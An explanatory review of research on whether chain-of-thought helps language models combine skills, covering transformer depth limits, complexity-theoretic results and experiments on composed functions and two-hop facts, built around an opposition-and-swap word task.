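# Does chain-of-thought help language models combine skills, and how can an intermediate step trigger the wrong operation?

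## What does it mean for a language model to combine skills step by step?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It does nearly everything else by repeating that prediction. Such a model can usually give the opposite of "rich" or swap two words, but doing both in one task is harder. For several years, researchers have studied when it helps to have the model write down the result of one operation before starting the next.

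Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a fixed stack of blocks. An input stage turns each token into a list of numbers. In every block, an attention layer lets each position draw on the positions before it, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. After the last block, an output stage turns the numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each run through the stack, called a forward pass, yields one new token. The program appends that token to the input and runs the stack again, so later tokens can depend on the model's earlier output.

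A transformer has the same number of blocks whether the question is easy or hard. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that a model therefore cannot spend more computation on a harder problem if it must answer at once. If it writes more tokens before answering, each token gets its own pass through the blocks, and later passes can use the tokens produced by earlier ones.

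### Answering directly and answering in steps

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. It often includes a few solved cases, known as in-context examples, and the model infers from them what to do with the new case at the end. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that the examples don't change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Whatever the model picks up from the examples is gone at the next call unless the user supplies them again.

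Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed how a model answers by changing the solved examples in its prompt. In their illustration, the model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt opens with a solved problem about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the solution gave only the answer, 11, the model also gave only an answer, 27, which was wrong. When the solution also explained that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

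The bare reply is direct answering: the model produces the final answer with no written intermediate results. The longer reply is chain-of-thought, in which the model writes intermediate results before the answer and then reads them back as input. In symbols, with x for the question, r for one written step and y for the answer, direct answering depends on a single probability, p(y | x). A chain depends on a product, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, write out for any number of steps and which for one written step is

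p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

Note that x appears in both factors. The question is still in view, in full, when the model writes its answer.

Working step by step can improve a model's accuracy and still leave most of its answers wrong. Nye and colleagues asked a model with 137 billion parameters to evaluate polynomials such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1. It got 8.8% right when answering directly, and 20.1% right when the four examples in the prompt showed the value of each term (for the polynomial above, −7, 7 and 5) before the total.

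### Skills, composite tasks and the running example

A skill, or component skill, is a single operation that a model can perform correctly in isolation. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (Xu, Shi and Liang, 2024) distinguishes two ways of combining skills. Composing by parts applies different skills to different pieces of the input. For example, if the rule is to add one to numbers and capitalise words, "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". Composing by steps feeds the result of one skill into another, so the answer is f(g(x)), with g applied first. Here, a composite task is one that requires composing two or more skills by steps, in a set order.

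Compositional generalisation means succeeding on new combinations of known skills, ones that did not appear in training or in the prompt. In the standard example, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), a person who learns a new verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Researchers call a test case in-distribution when it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution when it differs in some stated respect, such as an unseen combination of skills.

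The running example is a word task from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*. The symbol * in front of two words means "replace each word by its opposite", and the symbol # after them means "swap the two words". A prompt might look like this:

| Part of the prompt | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-task example (opposition) | * Dry Lie | Wet Stand |
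| Simple-task example (swap) | Sad Less # | Less Sad |
| Composite example | * Eager Proud # | Humble Listless |
| Query | * Rich Humble # | left for the model |

The correct answer is "Proud Poor". With chain-of-thought, the composite example also shows its middle line, and the model should turn "* Rich Humble #" into "Poor Proud #" and then into "Proud Poor". The middle line drops the * because the words have already been replaced with their opposites, and keeps the # because they still need to be swapped. The two operations give the same final answer in either order, so the set order affects only what the middle line should contain.

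Liu and colleagues chose arbitrary symbols so that the models would have to learn their meanings from the prompt. The models can already give "wet" as the opposite of "dry", but nothing in their training links * to opposites.

Opposition may not be a skill that these models reliably have. When Xu and colleagues tested the operations one at a time on nine open models, every model scored 100% on swap but only between 51% and 68% on opposition. Part of that shortfall probably comes from the scoring, which accepts one exact answer. The data pair "Lie" with "Stand", so a model that wrote "Truth" would get no credit. A wrong answer on opposition and swap together therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure to combine them. Capitalisation and swap are a clearer test because the models scored at least 98% on each alone. On the combination, they scored between 0% and 42% when the prompt showed only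 the separate skills.

### Execution, selection and carrying

To produce a correct chain, the model must do three things. It must execute each skill properly, which for opposition means finding the right opposites. It must select the right skill at each step, so after "Poor Proud #" it must apply only the swap. And it must carry the intermediate result forward, so that it swaps "Poor Proud" and not the words of the original question. The table compares the correct chain with three invented faulty ones.

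| Fault | Middle line | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | Poor Proud # | Proud Poor |
| Execution: wrong opposite of "humble" | Poor Meek # | Meek Poor |
| Selection: opposition and swap, where only swap is due | Poor Proud # | Humble Rich |
| Carrying: "Rich" slips back in from the question | Poor Proud # | Proud Rich |

A model can pass every test of executing a skill and still fail to select the right one, because the usual test of a single skill requires no choice. If every example in the prompt shows a swap, the model only has to keep swapping. In a mixed prompt such as the one above, it has to work out which of the demonstrated operations to apply at the current step, while the * in the original question remains visible.

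The final line does not always reveal which fault occurred. For example, a model asked to replace the words in "Rich Humble" with their opposites and then swap their order may correctly write "Poor Proud" as its middle line. If it then selects the wrong operation and applies both steps to that line instead of only the swap, it gets "Humble Rich", because taking opposites twice restores the original words. It gets the same answer if it fails to carry the middle line forward and swaps the original words instead. Distinguishing these faults requires either using a task whose operations do not cancel when repeated or examining the model's internal computation.

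The distinction between choosing an operation and carrying it out also applies outside word puzzles. The error taxonomy in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) separates using the area formula to find a circle's circumference from setting up 3 × 7 correctly but computing 22. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 77 cases of applying an inappropriate theorem and 61 of incorrect numerical calculation. Some problems fall into several classes, so these counts are not shares of a single total, but applying an inappropriate theorem was at least as common as miscalculating. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), an earlier study of formal proofs, similarly found that the best models of the time nearly always wrote logically valid steps, and that their failed proofs mostly went wrong at a valid step that led away from the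 goal.

Li and colleagues tested something closer to carrying. They gave open models tasks that repeat one easy operation many times, including a parity task (keeping track of whether a count is odd or even) worded as a list of named people's actions. At 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling a wrong name. This is carrying only in a broad sense, because the names are in the question rather than in an earlier step, but these errors are clearly failures to retrieve the right item from earlier text.

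There is also some evidence from inside the models. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to identify which of eight operations it was performing at each stretch of reasoning, such as recalling a formula, deducing or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, the classifier scored 0.937, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.849 for the best classifier that used only the words. The signal weakened but did not vanish when a step contained a factual error, which fits the idea that a model can perform a recognisable operation incorrectly. When the researchers blocked access to the preceding reasoning, the signal at the start of a step changed, so the text already written helps determine the next operation.

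Those eight categories are much coarser than "opposition or swap". Another model, GPT-5, supplied the labels, which matched the human majority on 64 of 84 checked passages. The result shows that the operation under way leaves a trace, but not that the model chose the right operation.

Writing steps down most directly affects how a model carries results from one step to the next. A 2026 survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, describes written intermediate work as a working memory that later steps can reuse, but adds that this memory does not constrain or check the move from one state to the next. For example, a model can correctly write "Poor Proud #", but nothing then forces it to perform the swap.

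### Where the ideas came from

The first results on this question predate the use of transformers to study it. Lake and Baroni built a test called SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around left" that a network must translate into sequences of actions. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input word by word. On a random split of the commands, the best network got 99.8% right. But when the training data showed "jump" only by itself and other verbs in every kind of combination, the best network got only 1.2% right on combinations that included "jump". The best score was much higher, 90.3%, in the same test with "turn left", whose action also appeared inside many other training sequences. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, soon argued that SCAN does not always capture the generalisation it was built to test. They reversed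 the task, mapping actions back to commands, and found that models which did well in one direction did not necessarily do well in the other.

To improve language models' weak arithmetic and weak prediction of what a program will output, Nye and colleagues had them write intermediate steps in a space called a scratchpad, mostly by training them to do so. Wei and colleagues then obtained similar behaviour without further training, by putting eight hand-written examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In their experiments, the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold applied to the models of 2022, and Jeong and colleagues have since collected hundreds of correct reasoning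 traces from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Prompting, training on steps, and reasoning models

People use "chain-of-thought" for three different settings, and a result from one need not hold in another.

Wei and colleagues prompted a trained model without changing its parameters. The model has to infer from a handful of examples both what the operations are and when each one applies, so its choice of operation is most vulnerable to error in this setting. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question, without any examples, also raised scores considerably.

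Supervised fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's parameters so that it imitates given solutions, which can include written steps. Nye and colleagues used it to teach addition with a scratchpad, where the model writes its intermediate steps. For 29 + 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on 100,000 problems of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on sums of nine and ten digits, while models with one improved steadily as they grew larger. Every training example laid out the same procedure in the same order, which gave the model far more opportunity to learn which operation follows which than a prompt with five examples would.

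Reasoning models, a more recent development, write a long trace before every answer. Their developers train the trace as well as the answer, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. In what van Duijn and colleagues call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check determines which attempts succeeded. Developers don't have to specify the sequence of operations, and the model can keep whatever habits of choosing and checking led to right answers.

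Much of the disagreement about whether chain-of-thought "works" arises because people switch between these settings without saying so. For instance, Liu and colleagues studied the running example by prompting twelve open models. Two were distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models, meaning that they learned by imitating a stronger model's output. The study did not include the most powerful systems, such as GPT-5. They found that a model can get the first step right but then apply both operations instead of only the swap, which is so far a finding about prompting.

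## Why might writing out intermediate results make combining skills easier?

A model that answers immediately runs through its fixed stack of blocks once, while a model that writes L steps first runs through it at least L times. Theorists have worked out how much these extra passes add to what a transformer can compute. They have also studied where a model has to store its skills and how much training it needs.

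### More computation in sequence

Some long calculations need only a few steps in a row. A network can add a thousand numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) largely in parallel, by counting how often each number occurs and combining the counts. Combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects is harder. A network can merge neighbouring pairs all at once, then merge pairs of the results, and so on, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the list. Complexity theorists conjecture that no network of reasonable size can combine the whole list in a fixed number of rounds.

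To make this precise, theorists compare a transformer with a circuit of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, as long as the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class NC¹ contains all of TC⁰ and allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. NC¹ is widely believed to be larger than TC⁰, but this is unproven.

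Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime number. If the conjecture holds, a transformer with a fixed number of blocks can't always solve either task by answering directly. Even if its width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grows as any fixed power of the input length, there is some length at which no such transformer gets every problem right. The proof assumes that the model's internal numbers have about log n bits of precision for an input of length n.

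With written steps, five blocks are enough to evaluate expressions of any length, and four are enough for the equations, without any growth in width. In the arithmetic chain, each line carries out one operation and copies the rest. Modulo 11, a chain might run

(2 + 4) × 5 − 3 → 6 × 5 − 3 → 8 − 3 → 5.

Attention finds the relevant symbols and copies them, and the feed-forward layers look up the result of a single operation. Each line becomes input for the next, so the "effective depth", as Feng and colleagues call it, grows with the length of the chain. Each line also lists the operations that remain, much as the # in "Poor Proud #" shows that a swap is still due.

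The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, for an input of length n, a transformer with t(n) written steps can do whatever a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can do in t(n) steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's work in roughly n² + t(n)² steps. The table gives the main consequences. Its first row comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier work.

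| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n, which may be little or no gain |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can compute, including the result of a list of shuffles |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

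A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only its current state. In the proof for these machines, the transformer reads the whole input first and then writes the states one by one. For each new state, attention fetches the next input symbol, and a feed-forward layer looks up which state follows from that symbol and the last state written.

This construction needs a slightly unusual transformer. Each attention head must give equal weight to the positions it picks and none to the others, and each layer must be able to normalise only a chosen part of its input. Simulating a Turing machine also requires that no position can attend to itself. The upper limits in the table hold without these assumptions.

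In practice, hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. Under that stricter assumption, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that answers directly can compute only functions in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T written steps and a width that grows as log n, the same kind of model can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on shuffles and two other tasks that theorists believe to be serial. Models that wrote out steps needed only a few blocks, while models that answered directly needed very many or failed altogether.

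Li, Liu and colleagues were motivated partly by earlier reports that chain-of-thought helps even when the solved examples contain incorrect steps. Those reports suggest that the form of a chain matters as well as its content. In the proofs, however, the content is essential. An extra pass helps because the last written token holds a state or result that the pass needs.

These limits on direct answering concern inputs that grow without bound, and they may not matter at ordinary lengths. Parity, for example, lies outside AC⁰, but Li, Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that one block was enough to compute it. Opposition followed by swap is only two operations, and a model with dozens of blocks has enough depth to do both in a single pass. Limited depth is therefore a poor explanation for failures on two operations, although it is a good one for failures on long chains of dependent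 operations.

### One copy of each skill

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, give a reason that applies even when a model combines only two skills. In their artificial task, the prompt names the functions in the order to apply them and then gives the data, so the model doesn't have to guess the task.

If F adds 3 and G doubles, then G(F(5)) is 16 and F(G(5)) is 13. Suppose training has placed F in block 4 of a model and G in block 8. To compute G(F(5)) in one pass, the model gets 8 from block 4 and then 16 from block 8. To compute F(G(5)), it must double first, but it doesn't get 10 until block 8, after the pass has gone through block 4. The model can answer directly only if it has a second copy of F after block 8 or a second copy of G before block 4.

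If the model writes its first result, it needs only one copy of each skill. In the first pass, it applies G in block 8 and writes 10. In the next pass, it starts again at the first block, with 10 in its input, and applies F in block 4.

The argument assumes that each skill is stored in one place, but a large pretrained model may well hold several copies of a common skill. The argument also applies only when the order of the operations changes the answer. Opposition and swap give the same answer in either order, so a model with one copy of each could answer directly, no matter which came first in its blocks.

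Ramesh and colleagues supported the argument with two constructions for three functions. For step-by-step output, they proved that a single-layer transformer can apply any three functions in sequence by running three times, once per function. Its attention looks up which function to apply next, and its feed-forward part stores a table of every function's result on every possible token. For direct answering, they proved that a three-layer transformer exists in which each layer applies one of the three functions. In general, the direct solution uses L layers for L functions.

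They did not prove that direct answering needs that many layers. One very wide layer could store every combination separately, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with L. They conjecture that a model of more reasonable width needs a number of layers proportional to L.

Extra copies also require extra training, and Ramesh and colleagues estimated how much. Suppose there are N skills, and each training example is a random combination of L of them. The training examples must include every skill at least once. This is like collecting random coupons until you have all N, which takes on the order of N log N draws on average.

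A step-by-step learner can use a skill learned at one step at all the others, so each combination gives it L useful draws, and it needs on the order of (N log N)/L combinations. A direct learner has a separate copy of each skill in each layer, and a skill in third place trains only the copy in the third layer. It therefore has L separate sets to complete. Each combination adds one draw to each set, so it needs on the order of N log N training combinations, more than the step-by-step learner by a factor of order L.

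With 20 skills in chains of five, for example, seeing every skill takes about 72 draws on average. A step-by-step learner would get that many draws from about 15 combinations, since each contains five skills. A direct learner would need about 72 combinations to see every skill in one layer, and somewhat more to do so in all five.

The estimate probably understates how many combinations a model needs to see to learn to answer directly. It is based on the assumption that seeing a skill once is enough to learn it, but a model learning to answer directly sees only the result of the whole combination and has to work out what each function contributed. In the paper's experiments, direct answering failed on some families of functions even with far more combinations than the estimate.

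### Less to learn at a time

Written steps can also turn an unfamiliar problem into familiar ones. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a small example in which training covers only products of single digits, multiplication by 10, and addition. The product 7 × 26 is out-of-distribution, but 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182 are all types of calculation covered in training. An explicit rule for splitting up the product supplies these steps, so the model only has to calculate each result.

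How much training can such splitting save? Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, a paper mostly from Microsoft Research, answer this for semiautomata. A semiautomaton is a machine that has a current state and updates it at every input by a rule that never changes:

s_t = π(s_{t−1}, w_t),

where s_t is the state after t inputs, w_t is the t-th input and π is the rule. The learner has to predict the final state after T inputs without being told the rule. During training it can ask for the state at any step, and each answer costs one label.

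Suppose the hidden rule is addition modulo 7, the starting state is 0, and the inputs are 3, 6, 4, 5, 1, 2, 6, 3. The states are then 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 0, 6, 2. Labelling every state requires eight labels. If the learner divides the sequence into four blocks and requests only the state at the end of each, it uses four labels.

| Block | State at the start | Inputs | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
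| 1 | 0 | 3, 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4, 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 6, 3 | 2 |

Each row is a complete small problem, because its starting state summarizes everything before it. A model that can solve two-input problems can therefore solve the eight-input problem by running four times, each time starting from its previous answer.

But errors add up across blocks. If the model gets at most 1 block in 16 wrong, a run of four goes wrong at most 4/16, or a quarter, of the time. With L blocks, the error on each must be at most 1/(4L) to guarantee a total error of at most a quarter. Shorter blocks are easier to learn, but the model has to solve them more accurately. If it goes straight to single steps, the two effects cancel and it needs on the order of T labels, as many as before.

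Rajaraman and colleagues get around this with boosting, a method that trains several mediocre models in turn, gives more weight in each round to the cases earlier models got wrong, and combines the models' predictions by vote. One round of splitting and boosting reduces the number of labels to the order of √T. Splitting the blocks repeatedly reduces it to 2^Õ(√log T), which grows more slowly than any power of T. Their algorithm would split a sequence of 65,536 inputs into 16 blocks, then split each block into 16, and so on, reaching single steps after four rounds. The Õ hides constants and slowly growing factors in the exponent, so the result describes very long sequences and doesn't give the number of labels for a chain of ten steps.

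In this setting, the large saving in labels comes from choosing which intermediate states to request, not from writing out every step. In the worst case, learning from full chains and learning from final states alone both require on the order of T labels. But full chains let the learner use far fewer sequences and keep its computation manageable, whereas learning from final states alone is intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

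The paper also extends this argument to reinforcement learning. Suppose a model can solve one block half the time, and a task consists of 20 blocks. If the blocks succeed or fail independently, the model gets all of them right about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward for a correct final answer. If training first rewards success on single blocks and then joins them into longer ones, the amount of training needed depends on the chance of solving one block and no longer grows exponentially with the number of blocks. This requires a way to check intermediate states as well as the final one.

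### From a possible model to a trained one

Even if suitable parameters exist, training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their upper limits also apply to trained models, but that their constructions don't imply that a model can learn to use its steps well. Ramesh and colleagues give the same explanation for why direct answering failed in their experiments even though a solution exists. Gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce errors, and it can settle on parameters that merely memorise the training combinations.

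Boman (2026) points out in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* that a model's failure on a task does not establish that its architecture makes the task impossible. Boman also cites evidence that transformers can imitate a finite-state machine through shallow shortcuts that don't follow the machine's steps.

Some theorists now study training directly, as in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). The semiautomata result is also about learning, but it covers only deterministic models that see the current state and current input. Rajaraman and colleagues note that this excludes transformers that can attend to the full history.

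That restriction affects the choice of operation because a model given only "Poor Proud #" could not look back at the * in the question and apply opposition again, the way an ordinary language model can.

The other results also either omit the choice of operation or fix it in advance. Ramesh and colleagues design matching position codes for their one-layer construction so that the model attends to the second function's name at the second step. When they estimate how much training the model needs, they assume it already knows which functions to apply. Feng and colleagues likewise choose parameters that make the model select the right operation on every line. These proofs show that a transformer can select the right operation when its parameters suit the task, but not that a pretrained model will do so after reading a few examples of what * and # mean.

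## Do models trained on worked steps handle combinations they have never seen?

When a large pretrained model succeeds on a combination of skills, outsiders usually can't rule out that its training text contained the same combination. So researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial data, where they know every combination a model has seen and can test it on combinations it hasn't seen.

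### Three thousand combinations from about a hundred

The cleanest design is still the one Ramesh and colleagues published in 2023. Their data are strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of their functions are bijections, here one-to-one lookup tables that replace each symbol with another. Each prompt names five functions to apply to the string. Each of the five positions has its own four functions plus the identity, which leaves the string unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations.

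The researchers trained 12-layer transformers on 100,000 examples from a limited set of these combinations. Examples in the step-by-step format show the string after every function, while those in the direct format show only the final string. The researchers tested each combination on 1,000 strings and measured the share of correct symbols in the final string. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Format | Functions combined | Combinations in training | Result |
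|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | Five bijections | About 100 of 3,125 | Nearly perfect on all 3,125 |
| Direct | Five bijections | 2,000 of 3,125 | Fails on new combinations |
| Direct | Two bijections | 500 of 625 | Fails on the other 125 |
| Direct | One permutation, one bijection | 250 of 625 | Succeeds on all 625 |

The third row shows that direct answering has problems besides long chains. The model had seen four-fifths of all the pairs and still couldn't work out the remaining fifth.

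Written steps alone were not enough, though. Ramesh and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on 50 combinations in the step-by-step format. Several of these networks scored about 100% on the combinations they had seen, but none scored above 29% on new ones. The researchers attribute the difference between LSTMs and transformers to attention, which lets a transformer look back at the function names in the prompt.

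### When direct answering also works

In the last row of the table, the first function is a permutation, which only reorders the six symbols, and the second is a bijection, which replaces symbols in place. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that direct answering succeeds here because the two functions act on separate features of the input, position and value. Neither function depends on the other's result, so a model's layers can compute them in either order.

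Opposition and swap are the same kind of pair, since opposition is a lookup table for words and swap is a permutation of two positions. So a pretrained model's failure to combine them without intermediate steps, given a few examples, doesn't show that the combination is inherently hard.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for many of the successes of direct answering. Two different sequences of functions can give the same output for every input, which the paper calls composition equivalence. If a model trained on one sequence and is tested on the other, it can get the right answer by reusing what it learned about the first. For example, a model that trained on opposition followed by swap and then passed a test on the reverse order might not have combined the two functions.

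To measure the effect, the researchers used six string functions, including sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. They grouped equivalent sequences of these functions and varied how many groups had members in both the training and the test set. When no group had members in both, the accuracy of direct models fell to near zero. The researchers counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on as little as 1% of random inputs, and they merged groups linked by chains of such matches. The near-zero result therefore applies to test sequences that have very little in common with anything in training.

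Equivalence can't explain the success with a permutation and a bijection, however, because different pairs always compute different functions. The permutation has no effect on a string such as "aaaaaa", so we can tell which bijection the sequence contains from the outputs for such strings. We can then identify the permutation from strings of different symbols. The model therefore handled pairs whose overall effect was new to it.

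### Selecting and executing inside the model

Ramesh and colleagues also found that a single-layer transformer was enough for the step-by-step task, which made its attention easy to read. As the model wrote each new symbol, it attended mainly to the name of the function due at that step and the symbol to which that function applied.

To find where the model computes the function, the researchers applied the network's final output stage after each attention and feed-forward layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The accuracy of these early answers rose sharply after feed-forward layers near the end of the network and rarely after attention layers. (One caption in the paper's appendix reverses this, probably by mistake.) They conclude that attention selects the function and the feed-forward layers execute it.

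If the researchers are right, selection and execution happen in different parts of the network and can fail separately. If attention settles on the wrong function name, the feed-forward layers would correctly compute the wrong function. But the evidence is only observational, because the researchers didn't redirect attention to another name to see whether the model would then apply that function. They also suspect that deeper models spread the functions over several layers.

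Selection is also unusually easy in this task. The third step always uses the third name in the prompt, so the model only has to keep track of its place. In the running example, by contrast, the model has to recognize that the middle line no longer contains the * but still contains the #.

### Facts that the model has seen only one at a time

A second group of experiments uses facts instead of functions. Answering a two-hop question requires two facts linked by a bridge, an item that the question doesn't state. For example, the bridge in "Which continent contains the country whose capital is Paris?" is France.

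Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations and gave each entity 20 facts, or 40,000 in all. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all of these facts and on two-hop questions built from only 95% of them. One version learned to give only the final answer, and another learned to write the bridge first.

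The in-distribution test questions were new but used the same 95% of the facts. Without the bridge, the model learned to answer them only long after it had memorised the training set, a delayed jump called grokking. With the bridge, it was nearly perfect within about 4,000 training steps.

The out-of-distribution questions joined facts from the other 5%, which the model had seen only individually. Even after millions of training steps, the model learned to answer these questions only if it was trained with the bridge. A version with only two layers reached 99.4% accuracy when trained this way.

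Yao and colleagues describe these questions as testing new pairs of relations, but this doesn't seem to match how they made the data. They write in their appendix that they split the facts, not the relations, into 95% and 5%. There are 40,000 possible ordered pairs of relations, and the main runs used about 274,000 two-hop training questions. If the split was random, nearly every pair appeared in training, about seven times on average. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) follows the same procedure and also describes splitting the facts. The test therefore seems to show that a model can apply a familiar pattern of two lookups to facts it learned separately. This result is useful, but weaker than Ramesh and colleagues' success with new sequences of functions.

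Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, found the same contrast when they excluded a tenth of the entities from all the combined training examples. On two-hop questions about those entities, a 12-layer transformer scored 100% with written steps and 0% without them. When asked to sort three entities by an attribute, it scored 92% with steps and 18% without.

But steps didn't help with a task called intersection, where the model has to find the one entity that meets several conditions. With two conditions, it wrote the intermediate steps correctly 93% of the time but gave the right answer only 1% of the time. With three conditions, the figures were 84% and 7%. Correct intermediate results don't help much if the model hasn't learned how to get the answer from them.

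Whether direct answering fails also depends on how the training data present each fact. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), an 8-layer model answered out-of-distribution two-hop questions directly once its training data also included the single facts in a format that matched the second hop. This fits the argument that a model answering directly needs a copy of each skill in every part of the network where it might use that skill. Training on ordinary single-fact examples may store a fact only in the layers where the model needs it for a first hop.

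### Two stages, and what false steps do to them

Yao and colleagues split their limit on out-of-distribution error in the same way as the probability of a chain, with one part for the written steps and one for the answer given those steps:

error² ≤ (2R²α / N) · (D_steps + D_answer)

The error here is how much worse the model does on test questions than on training questions. N is the number of training examples, α is the share of test questions that are out-of-distribution, and R limits how widely the loss can vary. D_steps measures how much the steps needed for the test questions differ from the steps taught in training. D_answer measures the same difference for the answers, given the question and the steps. Both differences are zero when training and test match perfectly.

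If a model writes "Poor Proud #" and then "Humble Rich", the written step is correct but the answer is wrong. The formula allows for this, since D_steps can be tiny while D_answer is large. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that a model will fail. It also doesn't explain why either term should be small for new questions, which only experiments can establish.

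Yao and colleagues tested whether the trained model works in two stages by replacing individual internal activations with ones from a run on a slightly different question and checking whether the output changed. They also used the model's output stage to read what each layer had computed so far. In the first stage, the model looks up the bridge and writes it. For in-distribution questions, the bridge was readable by layer 3, compared with layer 5 in the model that answered directly. For out-of-distribution questions, it wasn't readable until layer 5, even with written steps.

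The second stage matters more for choosing the right operation. The model produced the final answer from the bridge it had just written and the second relation, and no longer used the original entity or the first relation, although both were still in its input. Training on two-hop chains had taught it to ignore the operation it had already carried out. In the running example, a model must likewise ignore the * in the question once it has written the opposites, but it has to learn this from a few examples.

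Yao and colleagues also put errors into the two-hop training examples of their two-layer model by replacing either the final answer or the bridge with a random entity. The table gives accuracy on in-distribution questions first, then on out-of-distribution questions.

| Training examples with an error | Wrong final answer | Wrong bridge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% / 99.4% | 100.0% / 99.4% |
| 5% | 99.0% / 97.8% | 53.3% / 51.3% |
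| 20% | 95.1% / 77.6% | 10.6% / 7.5% |
| 40% | 86.6% / 49.1% | 1.8% / 0.3% |

A wrong bridge does far more damage than a wrong final answer. In one case, the researchers traced a model's wrong bridge to a corrupted training example that began with the same entity and relation but had a different second relation. A single false first step in the training data can therefore cause errors on other questions that begin the same way.

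Errors did much less harm to a pretrained model. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on worked solutions to mathematical problems and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 69.4% after training on clean solutions and 68.8% after training on solutions with the highest level of errors and gaps in their formulas. Presumably the model could already do the arithmetic and mainly learned how to lay out a solution. The small model had to learn the facts from its training data, so false ones did more damage.

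### How small do the steps have to be?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, varied how many of the steps appear in the training data. In one task, the model counts the ways to reach the last square of a path with jumps of one, two or three squares, when some squares are forbidden. The count for each allowed square is the sum of the counts for the three squares before it. With no forbidden squares, the counts begin 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13.

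Researchers trained 6-layer transformers on paths of 20 and 40 squares and tested them on paths of 30. Models that answered directly scored 83% on the trained lengths and 21% on the new one. Models that wrote the steps scored 100% and 81%, even though the researchers also checked their intermediate values. On a second task, finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, direct models fell from 97% to 14% on a new length, while models with steps fell from 99.5% to 75%. More data helped direct models little, and they still scored only about 30% on new lengths after 10 million examples.

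The researchers then deleted steps at random from the training chains. Models did best on new lengths when the chains kept 70% or all of their steps, and worse when they kept only 30% or 50%. But random deletion makes the chain unpredictable as well as coarser, because the model can't tell which step will be missing next.

The information a step repeats from earlier text can matter as much as the number of steps. Wang and colleagues trained models to recover equations from data, and compared chains that restated the information each step needed with chains that didn't. On the harder version of the task, accuracy on problems of a new size was about 95% with the restated information and 13% without it. The models trained without it had also done poorly on the training problems (44%), so restating helped models learn the task as well as generalise.

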